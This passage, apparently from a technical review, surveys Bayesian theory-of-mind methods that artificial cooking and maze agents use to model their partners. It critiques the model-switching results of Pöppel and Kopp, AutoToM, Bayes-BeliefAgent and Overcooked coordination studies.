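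In the earlier example with three cooks and six sub-tasks, each exact update took 4.3 seconds, so six hours would be enough for 5,000 updates. At one update per step, the preparation would save computation overall only after the observer had played 50 runs of 100 steps. The comparison is rough because the preparation also teaches the observer how to act.

When the computation happens may matter more than how much there is, though. An observer with half a second per step can't use an answer that takes 4.3 seconds, even if it will play only one run. Training a model in advance is worthwhile in that case if the designer can simulate realistic partners. If the kitchen changes every day, the designer would have to repeat the training too often, and inverse planning over a short list of hypotheses would probably be more practical.

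## Starting with a simple model and switching when it fails

An observer can change its model of its partner during a task. Most cooks know where the tomatoes are in their own kitchen, so the observer can start by assuming that its partner does too. It needs to consider mistaken beliefs only if the partner does something this assumption can't explain. The difficulty is deciding how much odd behaviour to tolerate before changing models.

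In *Satisficing Models of Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Pöppel and Kopp (2018) proposed a rule for this decision and tested it on people finding their way through mazes. *Satisficing Mentalizing*, their extended study from 2019, analyses the same runs in more detail and is the source of the maze with 192 hypotheses.

### People with different knowledge of a maze

Pöppel and Kopp recruited 122 people online, who completed 687 runs in six mazes. Each person played under three conditions:

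- With full information, people saw the whole maze and the one exit they had to reach.
- With hidden colours, they saw the whole maze and four exits, and had to find the exit of a given colour. An exit showed its colour only when they had a clear line of sight to it.
- With a hidden map, they saw the one exit they had to reach, but only the parts of the maze within three blocks of them.

When people had full information, over 83% of runs were at most 20% longer than the shortest path. That share fell to about 32% when the map was hidden and to less than 8% when the colours were hidden, because people had to search. The effect also depended on the maze. In one where the best route led almost straight to the exit, people with a hidden map walked nearly as directly as people who could see everything.

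The runs are a harder test than the animations Baker and colleagues used in 2009, because real people chose every step, and some of those steps were careless.

### The full model and three simpler ones

The observer in this study knows the layout and the colour of every exit, but not which exit the person wants or how much the person knows. The full model keeps all of this uncertain:

P(next action) = Σ P(action | g, e, m) × P(g) × P(e) × P(m)

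Here g is the colour of the exit the person wants, e is the arrangement of colours the person believes to be true, and m is the person's knowledge of the map. The sum is over every combination of g, e and m. The likelihood follows the soft-max rule with β = 1.5.

Pöppel and Kopp simplified the model by fixing some of the beliefs. If the observer assumes that the person knows the colours and the layout, only g remains uncertain:

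P(next action) = Σ P(action | g, true colours, true map) × P(g)

They built one simple model for each condition.

| Model | Person's belief about the colours | Person's knowledge of the map | Hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All known | Correct | Complete | 4 |
| Colours unknown | Any of 24 arrangements | Complete | 96 |
| Map unknown | Correct | Only what the person has seen | 4 |
| Full | Any of 24 arrangements | Either of the above | 192 |

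### The switching rule

The observer doesn't know which condition a person is in, so it has to choose a model from the person's actions. It measures how badly a model is doing by its surprise, −ln P(action). An action that the model predicted with certainty has a surprise of zero, and one that it gave a probability of 0.5 has a surprise of 0.69. The rule works as follows:

1. The observer starts with the all-known model.
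2. After each action, it adds that model's surprise to a running total.
3. If the total passes a threshold, initially 20, the observer replays the whole run so far in all three simple models. It continues with the one that has the lowest total surprise, which may be the model it was already using.
4. It raises the threshold by half, so that it doesn't keep re-evaluating. The second threshold is 30 and the third is 45.

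The full model is never one of the candidates. Pöppel and Kopp based the initial threshold on the average surprise in some of the runs with full information. They report that other values near 20 gave similar results.

In the corridor example with β at 1.5, an observer that is sure of the goal assigns a probability of 0.95 to a step towards it and 0.05 to a step away. A step away has a surprise of about 3, so seven of them would pass the threshold.

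In one run with a hidden map, a person followed a shortest path to the exit for 17 steps, then began exploring a dead end. The observer switched to the map-unknown model after the 19th step. The observer was much slower to switch in a run with hidden colours. At the 34th step, the person looked at an exit and turned away from it, which someone who already knew the colours would have had no reason to do. But the colours-unknown model had predicted the earlier steps so poorly that its total was still the highest, and the observer didn't adopt it until after the 64th step. At people's average pace of about 0.59 seconds per step, the delay would have lasted about 18 seconds.

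The threshold can also cause false alarms. If a person crosses an open area where two moves are always equally good, even a correct model gives each move a probability of at most 0.5. The total then passes 20 after 29 steps, although the person has done nothing odd. Pöppel and Kopp therefore tested a second measure:

surprise = ln(1 + P_max − P(action))

P_max is the highest probability the model assigned to any action, so any action tied for most likely has a surprise of zero. The ranking of the models stayed broadly the same, but the calculations took longer. This measure is also flawed as a way of choosing between models, because a model that assigns every action the same probability always has zero surprise, however useless its predictions are. It is probably safer to use the second measure to decide when to re-evaluate and the first to decide which model to adopt.

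### Accuracy and computing time

The table gives each model's average surprise per run, where lower is better, and its average computing time.

| Model | Full information | Hidden colours | Hidden map | All runs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All known | 13.8 | 75.4 | 54.6 | 47.8 | 1.2 ms |
| Colours unknown | 33.0 | 50.9 | 63.3 | 49.0 | 1.5 ms |
| Map unknown | 22.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 | 45.6 | 1.4 ms |
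| Full | 29.1 | 48.9 | 53.1 | 43.7 | 33.2 ms |
| Switching | 13.1 | 48.8 | 40.9 | 34.2 | 2.6 ms |

Switching had the lowest average in every condition and took about a thirteenth of the full model's time. The full model took about 33 milliseconds in each condition. Switching took 2.7 milliseconds with a hidden map, 3.0 with hidden colours, and 1.8 with full information, where it rarely had to re-evaluate.

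Individual runs varied widely around the averages, but switching produced surprise no higher than the full model's in 85% of all runs and in 69% of those with hidden colours.

Low surprise doesn't necessarily mean that the observer understood what the person knew. Some people with a hidden map or hidden colours happened to take the best route, so the all-known model predicted their moves well even though it was wrong about what they knew. This error is harmless if the observer only wants to keep out of its partner's way, but the observer needs to be right about the partner's beliefs when it is deciding whether to tell them where the tomatoes are.

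### Is the full model too flexible?

Pöppel and Kopp conclude that the full model has "too much flexibility" to make confident predictions, because it allows so many combinations of beliefs and goals that almost any action seems possible. This is partly right, since a model that spreads its probability over many hypotheses gives less to each. But this effect is limited in size, and is far too small to explain the full model's results.

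Exact Bayesian inference treats the full model as a mixture, or weighted average, of its hypotheses. One of the 24 arrangements is the true one, and one of the two kinds of map knowledge is complete. The all-known model is therefore part of the mixture, with a weight of 1/24 × 1/2 = 1/48. The other parts can only add probability, so for any run:

P_full(run) ≥ P_all-known(run) / 48

Taking negative logarithms turns this into a limit on surprise:

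surprise of the full model ≤ surprise of the all-known model + ln 48

The all-known model has a weight of 1/48, so exact inference could trail it by at most ln 48, or about 3.9, in the runs with full information. The full model trailed it by 15.3. The map-unknown model has the same weight, and the full model trailed it by 10.9 when the map was hidden. Both gaps are well above 3.9, so flexibility alone can't explain them.

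The explanation is probably in the equations. Pöppel and Kopp's full model updates its probabilities for the goal, the map knowledge and the belief about colours separately, then multiplies them to make a prediction, rather than keeping a probability for each combination of mental states. It also updates the belief about colours only when an exit comes into view, never from the direction the person walks. In 2018, they noted that their equations treat the two kinds of belief as independent and that other versions are possible.

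An example shows how much information this can lose. Suppose the tomato and the lettuce are in closed boxes at opposite ends of the corridor. The observer doesn't know which vegetable the partner wants or which box the partner thinks the tomato is in. β is 1, and the partner steps left.

| Partner wants | Partner thinks the tomato is | Before the step | After the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato | On the left | 0.25 | 0.44 |
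| Tomato | On the right | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Lettuce | On the left | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Lettuce | On the right | 0.25 | 0.44 |

The observer has learned that the partner is probably going to the left-hand box, and gives another left step a probability of 0.79. But the probability that the partner wants the tomato is still 0.44 + 0.06 = 0.5, and so is the probability that the partner thinks the tomato is on the left. An observer that stores only these two numbers therefore still gives the next left step a probability of 0.5. After four left steps, its total surprise is 2.8, compared with 1.2 for exact inference. The total is also 1.2 for an observer that assumes the partner knows what is in each box, so allowing for uncertainty about the partner's beliefs doesn't make exact inference worse at predicting the partner's steps here.

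The maze results fit this explanation. According to Pöppel and Kopp, the inferences of the full and colours-unknown models became noticeably more certain only when an exit came into view. In the runs with full information, the colours-unknown model trailed the all-known model by 19.1, although exact inference would have kept the gap to at most ln 24, or 3.2.

The full model's computing time may also be due more to the program than to the method. The map-unknown model takes 1.37 milliseconds to handle four goals. Repeating its calculation for each of the 24 colour arrangements would take 32.8 milliseconds, which is almost exactly the difference in time between the full model and the simple ones. The program therefore probably worked out the same four distances 24 times. If it had worked them out once and reused them across hypotheses, the full model might have taken about 2.9 milliseconds,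 the combined time of the colours-unknown and map-unknown models.

The study therefore shows that simple models can outperform this particular full model, but not that they must outperform exact inference. It also doesn't show how exact inference would have done with hidden colours, because neither model that assumes known colours did well there and the limit is too loose to be useful. Someone could find out by running exact inference on the original mazes, since Pöppel (2018) published the raw data and source code as *Data and Analysis for: Satisficing Models of Bayesian Theory of Mind*. Even the slow version would have kept up with the participants, who took far longer than 33 milliseconds to choose each step.

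### Scoring the rule in hindsight

The switching results also have a scoring problem. Pöppel and Kopp write that the observer's surprise for a run is identical to that of the model it ends up with, so they score the whole run as if the observer had used that model from the first step.

Suppose the all-known model reaches a total of 20.5 after 19 steps, while the map-unknown model's total for the same steps is only 15. The observer switches to the map-unknown model, and its score for those steps becomes 15. But its real-time score is 20.5, because it was using the all-known model's predictions while the person was walking, and any action it took depended on them.

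Hindsight scoring can only favour the switching rule, because the observer always switches to the model with the lowest total so far. The advantage is probably small with full information, where the observer re-evaluated about 0.3 times per run, and likely larger with a hidden map (1.6 times) and with hidden colours (2.4 times). With hidden colours, switching beat the full model by only 0.1, so it may well have done worse than the full model in real time.

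### Running the simple models side by side

An observer can avoid the threshold by running all three simple models at every step and taking a weighted average of their predictions. The weights start equal, and updating them with Bayes' rule makes each one proportional to exp(−total surprise). A model whose total is 2 lower than another's has 7.4 times the weight. In the example with totals of 20.5 and 15, the map-unknown model would have about 245 times the weight of the all-known model by the 19th step, and the observer would have been relying on it for some time.

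The argument that gave the limit of ln 48 applies here too. Each model starts with a weight of 1/3, so in each run the mixture's total surprise exceeds that of the best of the three models by at most ln 3, or about 1.1. This limit holds for predictions made in real time, even if the observer doesn't know in advance which model will be best.

We can use this limit to estimate how the mixture would have done in the mazes. The reported score for switching is always the total of one of the three models, so it can't be lower than the best model's total for that run. The mixture's average surprise would therefore be at most 1.1 higher than the averages reported for switching:

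| Condition | Switching, scored in hindsight | Most the mixture could score in real time | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 13.1 | 14.2 | 29.1 |
| Hidden colours | 48.8 | 49.9 | 48.9 |
| Hidden map | 40.9 | 42.0 | 53.1 |
| All runs | 34.2 | 35.3 | 43.7 |

Running all three models takes 1.2 + 1.5 + 1.4 = 4.1 milliseconds, compared with an average of 2.6 for switching, but the mixture spreads its computation evenly across steps. A switching observer does very little on most steps, then replays the entire run in every model at once. The standard deviation of its computing time was 10.9 milliseconds, four times the average. An observer with a fixed time budget for each step has to allow for the slowest step, so the mixture seems the better choice for these three models.

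Switching makes more sense when some of the models are much slower than the others, or when there are too many to run at every step. In a kitchen where the all-known model takes 0.08 seconds per step and a model with uncertain beliefs takes several seconds, the observer doesn't have time to run both at every step. But re-evaluation is then a problem, because replaying 60 steps in the slow model could take minutes. Pöppel and Kopp acknowledge that their version wouldn't scale to many models, and suggest trying the candidates in a fixed order, replaying only the surprising steps, or training another model to predict which candidate will be most useful.

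They also suggest adjusting the threshold to the situation. An observer could re-evaluate sooner when it has time to spare and wait when it is busy with a difficult step. But neither switching nor a mixture would have helped with the people in the mazes whose paths none of the models could explain.

### Assuming that the partner knows what the observer knows

In the mazes, the all-known model attributes the observer's own knowledge to the person being observed. Pöppel and Kopp chose this model as the starting point partly because people seem to do the same, which psychologists call an egocentric tendency.

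Pöppel and Kopp tested this in *Egocentric Tendencies in Theory of Mind Reasoning* (2019). New participants watched recordings of four of the maze runs. They could see the colour of every exit and were told that some of the players could not. At 22 points, they had to name the colour the player was looking for or answer that they didn't know. The analysis used answers from 110 people.

These people mostly named the nearest exit, even after the player had inspected two exits and turned away from both. They should have inferred from this that the player didn't know the colours, and so that walking towards the red exit wasn't evidence of wanting red. A model that assumed the player knew the colours had a correlation of 0.85 with their answers, compared with 0.40 for one that assumed the player didn't. An even simpler model had the highest correlation, 0.94. It holds one guess at a time, usually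 a nearby exit, and is more likely to replace that guess after an action that fits it badly.

Another 57 people first had to say whether the player knew the colours. They answered "I don't know" to the main question more often (14.9% of the time, compared with 4.7%), but the share who said the player didn't know the colours never exceeded 55%, even when this was obvious. It fell again as soon as the player headed for an exit. The researchers had fitted the models to the same answers, so the correlations are probably too high. Other experiments have found no egocentric bias in young adults who report someone's false belief directly, so the bias may depend on how much the task draws attention to beliefs.

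A shortcut that people take may not be a good one for an artificial observer. Quillien and Taylor-Davies (2026), in *Factive mindreading reflects the optimal use of limited cognitive resources*, provide a better argument by calculating which strategy is best for an observer that can process only limited information. In their task, someone puts an item in one of three boxes, and an actor who wants the item may or may not see where it goes. Sometimes the item then moves to a randomly chosen box without the actor seeing. The observer always knows where the item is and has to predict which box the actor will open.

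When information is scarce, the observer's best strategy is often to record only whether the actor knows where the item is, not where the actor thinks it is. If the actor knows, the observer uses its own knowledge to predict which box the actor will choose. If not, it treats all the boxes as about equally likely. In a kitchen with ten ingredients that could each be in ten places, there are 1,024 combinations of which locations a partner might know, but ten billion combinations of where the partner might think everything is.

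This strategy fails when the partner has a false belief. If someone moves the lettuce from the counter to the fridge while the partner is away, the observer expects that the partner might look anywhere, even though the counter is by far the most likely place. The strategy also fails if someone moves the lettuce and then puts it back, because the observer has already marked the partner as not knowing where it is. In that case, the limited observer did worse than one that recorded nothing about the partner.

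The strategy is still worthwhile if such cases are rare. In the main example, the actor sees the item placed 20% of the time and the item may move 5% of the time, so the actor has a false belief in fewer than 1% of trials. The advantage disappears when false beliefs are common, or when the observer would have to find out where the item is just to predict the actor. The calculation supports using the observer's own knowledge as a starting point, but it leaves out most of the work of turning the stored information into a prediction. It also doesn't test whether this starting point helps the observer infer goals, because the actor always wants the same item.

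Observers with more capacity often used a mixed strategy when hidden moves were rare. By default, they recorded what the actor knew, and they recorded the content of a belief only if the item had moved without the actor seeing. This resembles Pöppel and Kopp's rule, but the switch happens earlier. An observer that moves the lettuce while its partner's back is turned can start considering a false belief immediately, instead of waiting until the partner has walked to the wrong place.

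### Adding mental states when the answer is uncertain

Pöppel and Kopp had to build all of their models in advance. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, have a language model build one for each question. AutoToM, which did poorly at predicting actions in the comparison with ROTE, was designed to answer written questions about what someone in a story or video wants or believes. It begins with the fewest mental states that could answer the question and only the latest moment in the story. The language model suggests possible values for each state and estimates the probabilities, and Bayes' rule combines them. AutoToM then scores the result:

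utility = −entropy of the answer − α × number of mental states

If the model's utility is too low, the method tries adding a goal, a belief or an observation and keeps whichever addition raises the utility most. When no addition helps, the method includes an earlier moment and tries again.

In one example, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses, and a monkey damages them without her noticing. She then starts arranging them, and AutoToM has to infer whether she believes they are still fresh. Its first model includes only what she observed and what she believes, and gives each answer a probability of 0.5. The entropy is 0.693 and the penalty for including two mental states is 0.04, so the utility is −0.733. This is below the threshold of −0.693, so AutoToM adds her goal and her action, which lets it take into account that she is arranging the flowers. It would have stopped at the first model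 if either answer had reached a probability of about 0.64.

Across five sets of test questions, AutoToM was right 80.9% of the time, compared with 63.4% when GPT-4o, the language model it used, answered directly. A version with models that the researchers specified by hand reached 82.7%, so choosing the mental states automatically reduced accuracy only slightly. A version that always included every moment in the story, instead of starting small, used more computation and was less accurate, perhaps because the irrelevant events interfered with its inferences.

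AutoToM adds complexity when its answer is uncertain, whereas Pöppel and Kopp's observer re-evaluates when its predictions fail, and one can happen without the other. If the partner walks to an empty counter because she thinks the tomato is there, a model without beliefs may give a high probability to her wanting the plate beside the counter. AutoToM would accept that answer because the entropy is low. It also chooses the addition that makes the answer most certain, even if another would explain the person's actions better. If both vegetables lie to the partner's left, the observer is uncertain but nothing unexpected has happened, and adding beliefs would waste time. An observer could check both, and consider a richer model only if its predictions fail or its uncertainty affects what it should do next.

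Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that AutoToM sometimes leaves out a relevant mental state. It also needs several calls to a language model for each question, which makes it hard to use while a partner is moving.

### Relying on a fixed model until the learned one is ready

An observer may also want to start simply because it knows too little about a new partner to trust anything more detailed. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, built an agent that blends a fixed model of its partner with one that it learns during the interaction:

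prediction = r × learned model + (1 − r) × fixed model

The learned model is a particle filter in which each particle describes a different kind of partner, such as one that usually cooperates or one that copies the agent's last move. The reliability r depends on how closely the particles agree. If the fixed model gives cooperation a probability of 0.3 and the learned model gives it 0.9, the combined prediction is 0.42 when r is 0.2 and 0.78 when r is 0.8.

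They tested the agent in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do well if they cooperate but each can earn more by defecting. The fixed model assumes that the partner tends to choose whatever pays best, so it is biased towards predicting defection, even from a cooperative partner. Learning corrected this bias, but at best it raised the share of rounds in which both players cooperated only from 46.9% to 52.8%. The weight the agent gave to its partner's payoff mattered far more. Agents that gave it none didn't cooperate, even when they could learn about their partner. Better predictions might be more useful in a shared kitchen, where both cooks already want to make the salad.

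The blend protects the agent from a learned model that has had too little data, but it doesn't save computation because both models run all the time. Agreement between particles is a questionable measure of reliability. If all the particles make the same wrong prediction, r is high and the agent follows them. In a mixture weighted by total surprise, the learned model would lose influence whenever the fixed model predicted the partner better, even if the particles agreed closely.

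## Testing whether the estimate is good enough for the joint task

A designer has to measure how accurate the estimate is separately from how well the team does with it. An observer can predict its partner well and still be a poor teammate, for instance if it keeps walking towards a tomato after working out that its partner is already fetching it. It can also misread its partner without doing any harm if the best response is the same either way.

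### When an error changes the action

Suppose the partner is fetching either the tomato or the lettuce, and the observer has to decide which vegetable to fetch. The team earns 10 points if the two cooks bring different vegetables.

| Observer's action | Partner is fetching the tomato | Partner is fetching the lettuce |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the lettuce | 10 | 0 |
| Fetch the tomato | 0 | 10 |

Exact inference gives the tomato a probability of 0.85, so fetching the lettuce has an expected payoff of 8.5 and fetching the tomato 1.5. A quick approximation gives the tomato 0.60, which changes these payoffs to 6 and 4. The observer fetches the lettuce in both cases, so using the approximation doesn't reduce the payoff.

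If the approximation gives the tomato a probability of only 0.25, the observer fetches the tomato. According to the exact estimate, that action is worth 1.5 points, so the error loses 8.5 − 1.5 = 7 points. An approximation of 0.49 would lead to the same loss, because the observer's choice here depends only on whether the estimate is above or below 0.5.

With more intentions and actions, a designer can limit the loss using the total variation distance between the exact probabilities p and the approximate ones q:

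TV = ½ Σ |p(i) − q(i)|

If every payoff lies between 0 and R, then:

expected loss ≤ 2R × TV

This holds because replacing p with q changes the expected payoff of any action by at most R × TV. The observer can overrate the action it picks by up to that much and underrate the best action by up to the same amount. For the approximation of 0.60, TV is 0.25 and the bound is 5 points, although the actual loss is zero. For 0.49, the bound is 7.2 and the actual loss is 7. Once TV reaches 0.5, the bound is uninformative because no single decision can lose more than R.

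The bound compares the approximation with exact inference, which may also be wrong about the partner. It covers one decision at a time, so the payoffs have to include any later consequences of a mistake, such as a blocked doorway.

### Acting, hedging, waiting or asking

Now suppose the observer can also fetch a plate, which is worth 7 points whatever the partner is doing. An observer that averages over both intentions fetches the lettuce only if the tomato's probability is above 0.7. At 0.60 it fetches the plate, because the plate is worth 7 points and the lettuce is worth 6 on average. An observer that acts on the most probable intention, as Bayesian Delegation does, would fetch the lettuce.

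Averaging is the better rule if the probabilities are right. But if the exact figure is 0.85 rather than the approximate 0.60, choosing the plate loses the team 1.5 points, and the simpler rule of acting on the most probable intention happens to make the better choice. That rule needs only the right ranking, whereas averaging also needs reasonable probabilities. An observer using a method like HAICA's, whose numbers aren't reliable probabilities, should be careful about averaging.

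The observer could also wait for another step. In the corridor with β at 1, a step points to the right vegetable 88% of the time. With an estimate of 0.60, the expected payoff after seeing one more step is 8.8, compared with 7 for fetching the plate immediately. Waiting is worthwhile if the delay reduces the payoff by less than 1.8 points. With an estimate of 0.85, the same step raises the expected payoff only from 8.5 to 9.1, so the delay must reduce it by less than 0.6 points.

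An honest answer from the partner would guarantee 10 points, so a question is worth up to 3 points at 0.60 and up to 1.5 at 0.85. A better inference method could add no more than that to this decision. A rule like BALI's triggers a question whenever entropy is high, even if the answer couldn't change the action. Some agents instead ask too little. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) cites a coding benchmark, Ambig-SWE, in which language-model agents rarely asked about vague instructions and went ahead with brittle solutions.

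### Predicting a partner and responding to it

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict another agent, from functional theory of mind, the ability to respond well to it. They measure the functional kind by regret, which is how much less reward an agent earns than it would with the best possible response to that partner.

The researchers' simplest test is 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner that always plays the same move. A win adds one point and a loss subtracts one, so playing at random has a regret of about 1 per round. They also calculated the regret each model would have had by acting on its own predictions.

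| Model | Moves predicted correctly | Regret if it acted on its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| LLAMA-2 70B | 97% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 97% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B | 64% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

LLAMA-2 predicted the partner almost perfectly but played little better than random. Adding the prediction to the prompt didn't close the gap for Mixtral. Even when the researchers told a newer model, LLAMA-3 70B, what the partner was about to play, its regret was 0.24. DeepSeek's model, by contrast, played well but predicted badly. Its regret in this game rose to 0.91 against a partner that copied moves.

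These models are now old, so the numbers are weak evidence about current ones. The comparison is still useful to a designer because it shows how much of the regret comes from poor predictions and how much from poor choice of moves. For Mixtral, better predictions could have removed at most about 0.05 of the regret, and the remaining 0.49 came from how it chose its moves.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the knowing-doing gap. Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EnactToM*, looked for it in a simulated household where each agent has private information and can send only a few messages. For example, one agent might have to open a fridge and make sure a teammate in another room knows it is open. After each run, the researchers also asked the agents what their teammates knew. Agents could solve every task when they shared all their information.

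In the harder half of the benchmark, the seven models averaged 45% on the questions about teammates' knowledge, but none completed any task in all three attempts. These figures use different standards. When both are scored by single attempts, the models completed about 5% of the tasks, still far below their score on the questions.

In the easier half, however, both averages were about 19%, and four of the seven models completed tasks more often than they answered the questions correctly. Juneja and colleagues generated the harder tasks largely from examples that models had failed to complete, and this selection could have widened the gap.

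Their analysis of failures is more useful for repairing an agent. Of 40 failures they examined, 37 involved poor coordination of knowledge. In eight of them, an agent finished the physical job but never made sure that the teammate who needed to know about it had found out. In seven, an agent shared a crucial fact only after its partner had acted on a wrong guess.

### Replanning when the partner contradicts the estimate

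An agent may also fail to use a correct estimate because it is still busy with another action. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*. Their agent, Bayes-BeliefAgent, cooks burritos in a version of Overcooked. A language model picks one of 27 skills, such as fetching rice, and a simple controller carries it out. The agent normally calls the language model again only when the skill ends.

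The agent infers the partner's skill much as HAICA does, by computing how probable the partner's recent actions would be if its own controller were carrying out each candidate skill. The prior for each skill is proportional to the number of times the partner has completed it so far, plus one. If three of the partner's five completed skills were washing plates and there are six candidates, washing plates has a prior of 4/11, or 0.36, and a skill the partner has not yet completed has a prior of 1/11.

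The agent interrupts its own skill and consults the language model if all of these conditions hold:

1. The partner's recent actions have a probability below 0.04 under the skill that the agent thought most likely before the latest action.
2. That skill has been the leading candidate for at least three updates and has a probability of at least 0.65.
3. The agent is partway through a skill of its own and has not interrupted one in the last six steps.

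Suppose the agent is fetching rice because it thinks its partner is washing plates, but the partner then walks to the rice too. Someone washing plates would be unlikely to do that, so the agent stops and picks another job.

Equally good moves can cause false alarms, as in Pöppel and Kopp's mazes. The first condition, as printed, multiplies the probabilities of up to ten actions. If each step offers two equally good moves, the product falls below 0.04 after five steps, even for the correct skill. Averaging the surprise per action would avoid this.

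Goel and colleagues tested the agent in nine settings, pairing each of three kitchens with each of three groups of four artificial partners. The partners had learned different habits through reinforcement learning, such as tending to plate food but avoid washing up. In one kitchen, Forced Coordination, neither cook can finish an order alone.

There were four main baselines. ProAgent is a language-model planner that predicts its teammate's intention but doesn't interrupt a skill when the teammate changes course. Hypothetical Minds has a language model write and score guesses about the teammate's strategy. GAMMA trains with a wide range of generated partners. TALENTS, from *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), does too, but it also groups those partners into types and estimates its current partner's type during play. The table gives average rewards,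 with GPT-4o as Bayes-BeliefAgent's language model.

| Kitchen and partners' habits | Bayes-BeliefAgent | ProAgent | Hypothetical Minds | GAMMA | TALENTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, logistics | 1,533 | 732 | 608 | 1,189 | 1,212 |
| Open, cooking | 337 | 388 | 369 | 360 | 398 |
| Open, sourcing | 1,420 | 549 | 480 | 692 | 1,101 |
| Ring, logistics | 663 | 313 | 388 | 1,124 | 1,019 |
| Ring, cooking | 231 | 161 | 188 | 649 | 935 |
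| Ring, sourcing | 506 | 271 | 275 | 864 | 1,237 |
| Forced, logistics | 14 | 0 | 11 | 46 | 53 |
| Forced, cooking | 9 | 0 | 0 | 64 | 34 |
| Forced, sourcing | 18 | 9 | 0 | 54 | 38 |

Bayes-BeliefAgent beat the other language-model agents in eight settings, but at least one of the two trained agents beat it in seven. Goel and colleagues blame the language model's weak planning.

They also measured the belief-action gap. Of the decisions where the agent has correctly identified the partner's skill, this is the share where it still picks or continues a skill that doesn't complement the partner's. In the next table, the first number in each pair is for Bayes-BeliefAgent and the second is for the comparison agent.

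| Measure | Open | Ring | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's skill identified correctly | 0.79, 0.78 | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.61, 0.60 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.20, 0.41 | 0.28, 0.38 | 0.42, 0.47 |
| Complementary skill within three steps of a contradiction | 0.66, 0.39 | 0.54, 0.43 | 0.31, 0.26 |
| Both cooks doing the same skill | 0.15, 0.30 | 0.23, 0.30 | 0.37, 0.41 |

The paper labels the comparison agent ProAgent, but the differences in the gap are identical, in every setting, to those it reports elsewhere for Bayes-BeliefAgent with interruptions switched off. The second numbers therefore probably describe that version, which would explain why both agents identify skills equally well and would make this a cleaner test of interruption.

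Tests that removed other parts of the agent support the same conclusion. With the logistics partners in the open kitchen, the full agent earned a reward of 1,533. It earned 1,405 when it used the estimate to interrupt but did not give it to the language model, and 1,190 when the language model received the estimate but the agent never interrupted. However, the benefit of interrupting is statistically clear in only two of seven comparisons for reward and five of seven for the gap.

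Interrupting more often didn't reliably help. With the same partners, an agent that replanned every ten steps earned 1,490 and replanned 43 times per episode, while the full agent replanned twice. But with the cooking partners in the open kitchen, the agent that replanned every ten steps earned 515 and the full agent earned 337.

Such a large effect is hard to explain with so few interruptions. An episode has 2,400 steps and a skill lasts at most 30, so the agent makes at least 80 decisions. With the logistics partners in the open kitchen, narrowing the gap from 0.43 to 0.17 means improving about 17 of them. Two interruptions could do that only if each kept the cooks on separate jobs for a long time.

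The score for complementary skills also comes from a fixed table that ignores the state of the kitchen. The table counts two cooks preparing meat as a failure even if both orders need it. A payoff calculation like the one above would be a fairer test.

### Agents tuned to copies of themselves

The partners in that study were all artificial. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, provided early evidence of how much this can matter. They explain why cooperation is riskier than competition for an agent that expects the other player to act perfectly. In a competitive game, the agent gains from an opponent's mistake. In one of their cooperative examples, the agent picks a branch worth 8 points if its partner responds perfectly, but gets only 1 when the partner errs.

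Some agents trained with copies of themselves or with a population of similar agents. Others trained with a model that imitated people, built from about 16 recorded games per kitchen. The first group scored very well together, but much worse with a second imitation model standing in for a person. One agent in that group used only the top pot and waited there while its partner filled the bottom one.

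In a study with 60 people, the agents trained with the imitation model did better than the other agents in three of five kitchens and about as well as the best of the others in the remaining two. The advantage was smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned to work around the agents' habits, which the imitation model couldn't do. A test with fixed artificial partners can therefore exaggerate the differences between agents.

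The tests with planners bear more directly on inverse planning. A planner with the exact model of its partner did well, but one with a slightly different imitation model got stuck in loops and could do much worse.

It is less clear why training with copies fails. Carroll and colleagues thought it unlikely that a noisy human model helps simply by exposing an agent to more situations. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) later found that limited exposure to different situations explains most failures with new partners in the original game. Much of the problem disappeared when they also trained agents on situations that unfamiliar partners might create. They concluded that the original game is unsuitable for testing coordination with strangers, and designed kitchens where broad experience isn't enough.

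Language models that write programs now do well in those kitchens. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026), models wrote a cook's complete strategy as code, tested it with copies of itself, and revised it. In one kitchen where the cooks have to develop a convention while playing, agents conventionally trained with copies of themselves scored 145 with those copies and −81 with agents from other training runs. Programs by GPT-6 Astra scored 161 with copies of themselves and 155 with its programs from other runs. The results varied: in a wider version of the kitchen, programs by Claude Opus 5 scored 209 with copies of themselves but 120 with its programs from other runs.

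Chirra and colleagues point out that compatibility between separate runs of one method is necessary but not sufficient for working with strangers. They also tested agents in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, by pairing them with bots trained on human games. The best method combined the generated programs with ordinary training.

Tests with people have been encouraging but small. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) collected data from 119 participants and found that people scored higher with TALENTS than with GAMMA or an agent trained against a whole population. In *CooT* (2025), half of the 36 participants preferred an agent that adapts to its partner's recent behaviour over three alternatives, but the test used only one kitchen. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) plans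 to test whether the agents that rank highest with artificial partners also rank highest with people.

### How a wrong model of the partner affects the inferred goal

An inverse planner relies on assumptions about how people choose their actions, and these are never exactly right. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how large the resulting errors can be in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers numbers describing what a person values instead of choosing from a list of goals.

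Their negative result is that an arbitrarily small difference between the assumed and actual behaviour can produce a very large error. The proof changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the observer happened to see, which is unlikely to occur naturally. Under an additional condition, they prove a reassuring limit:

average squared error in the inferred values ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

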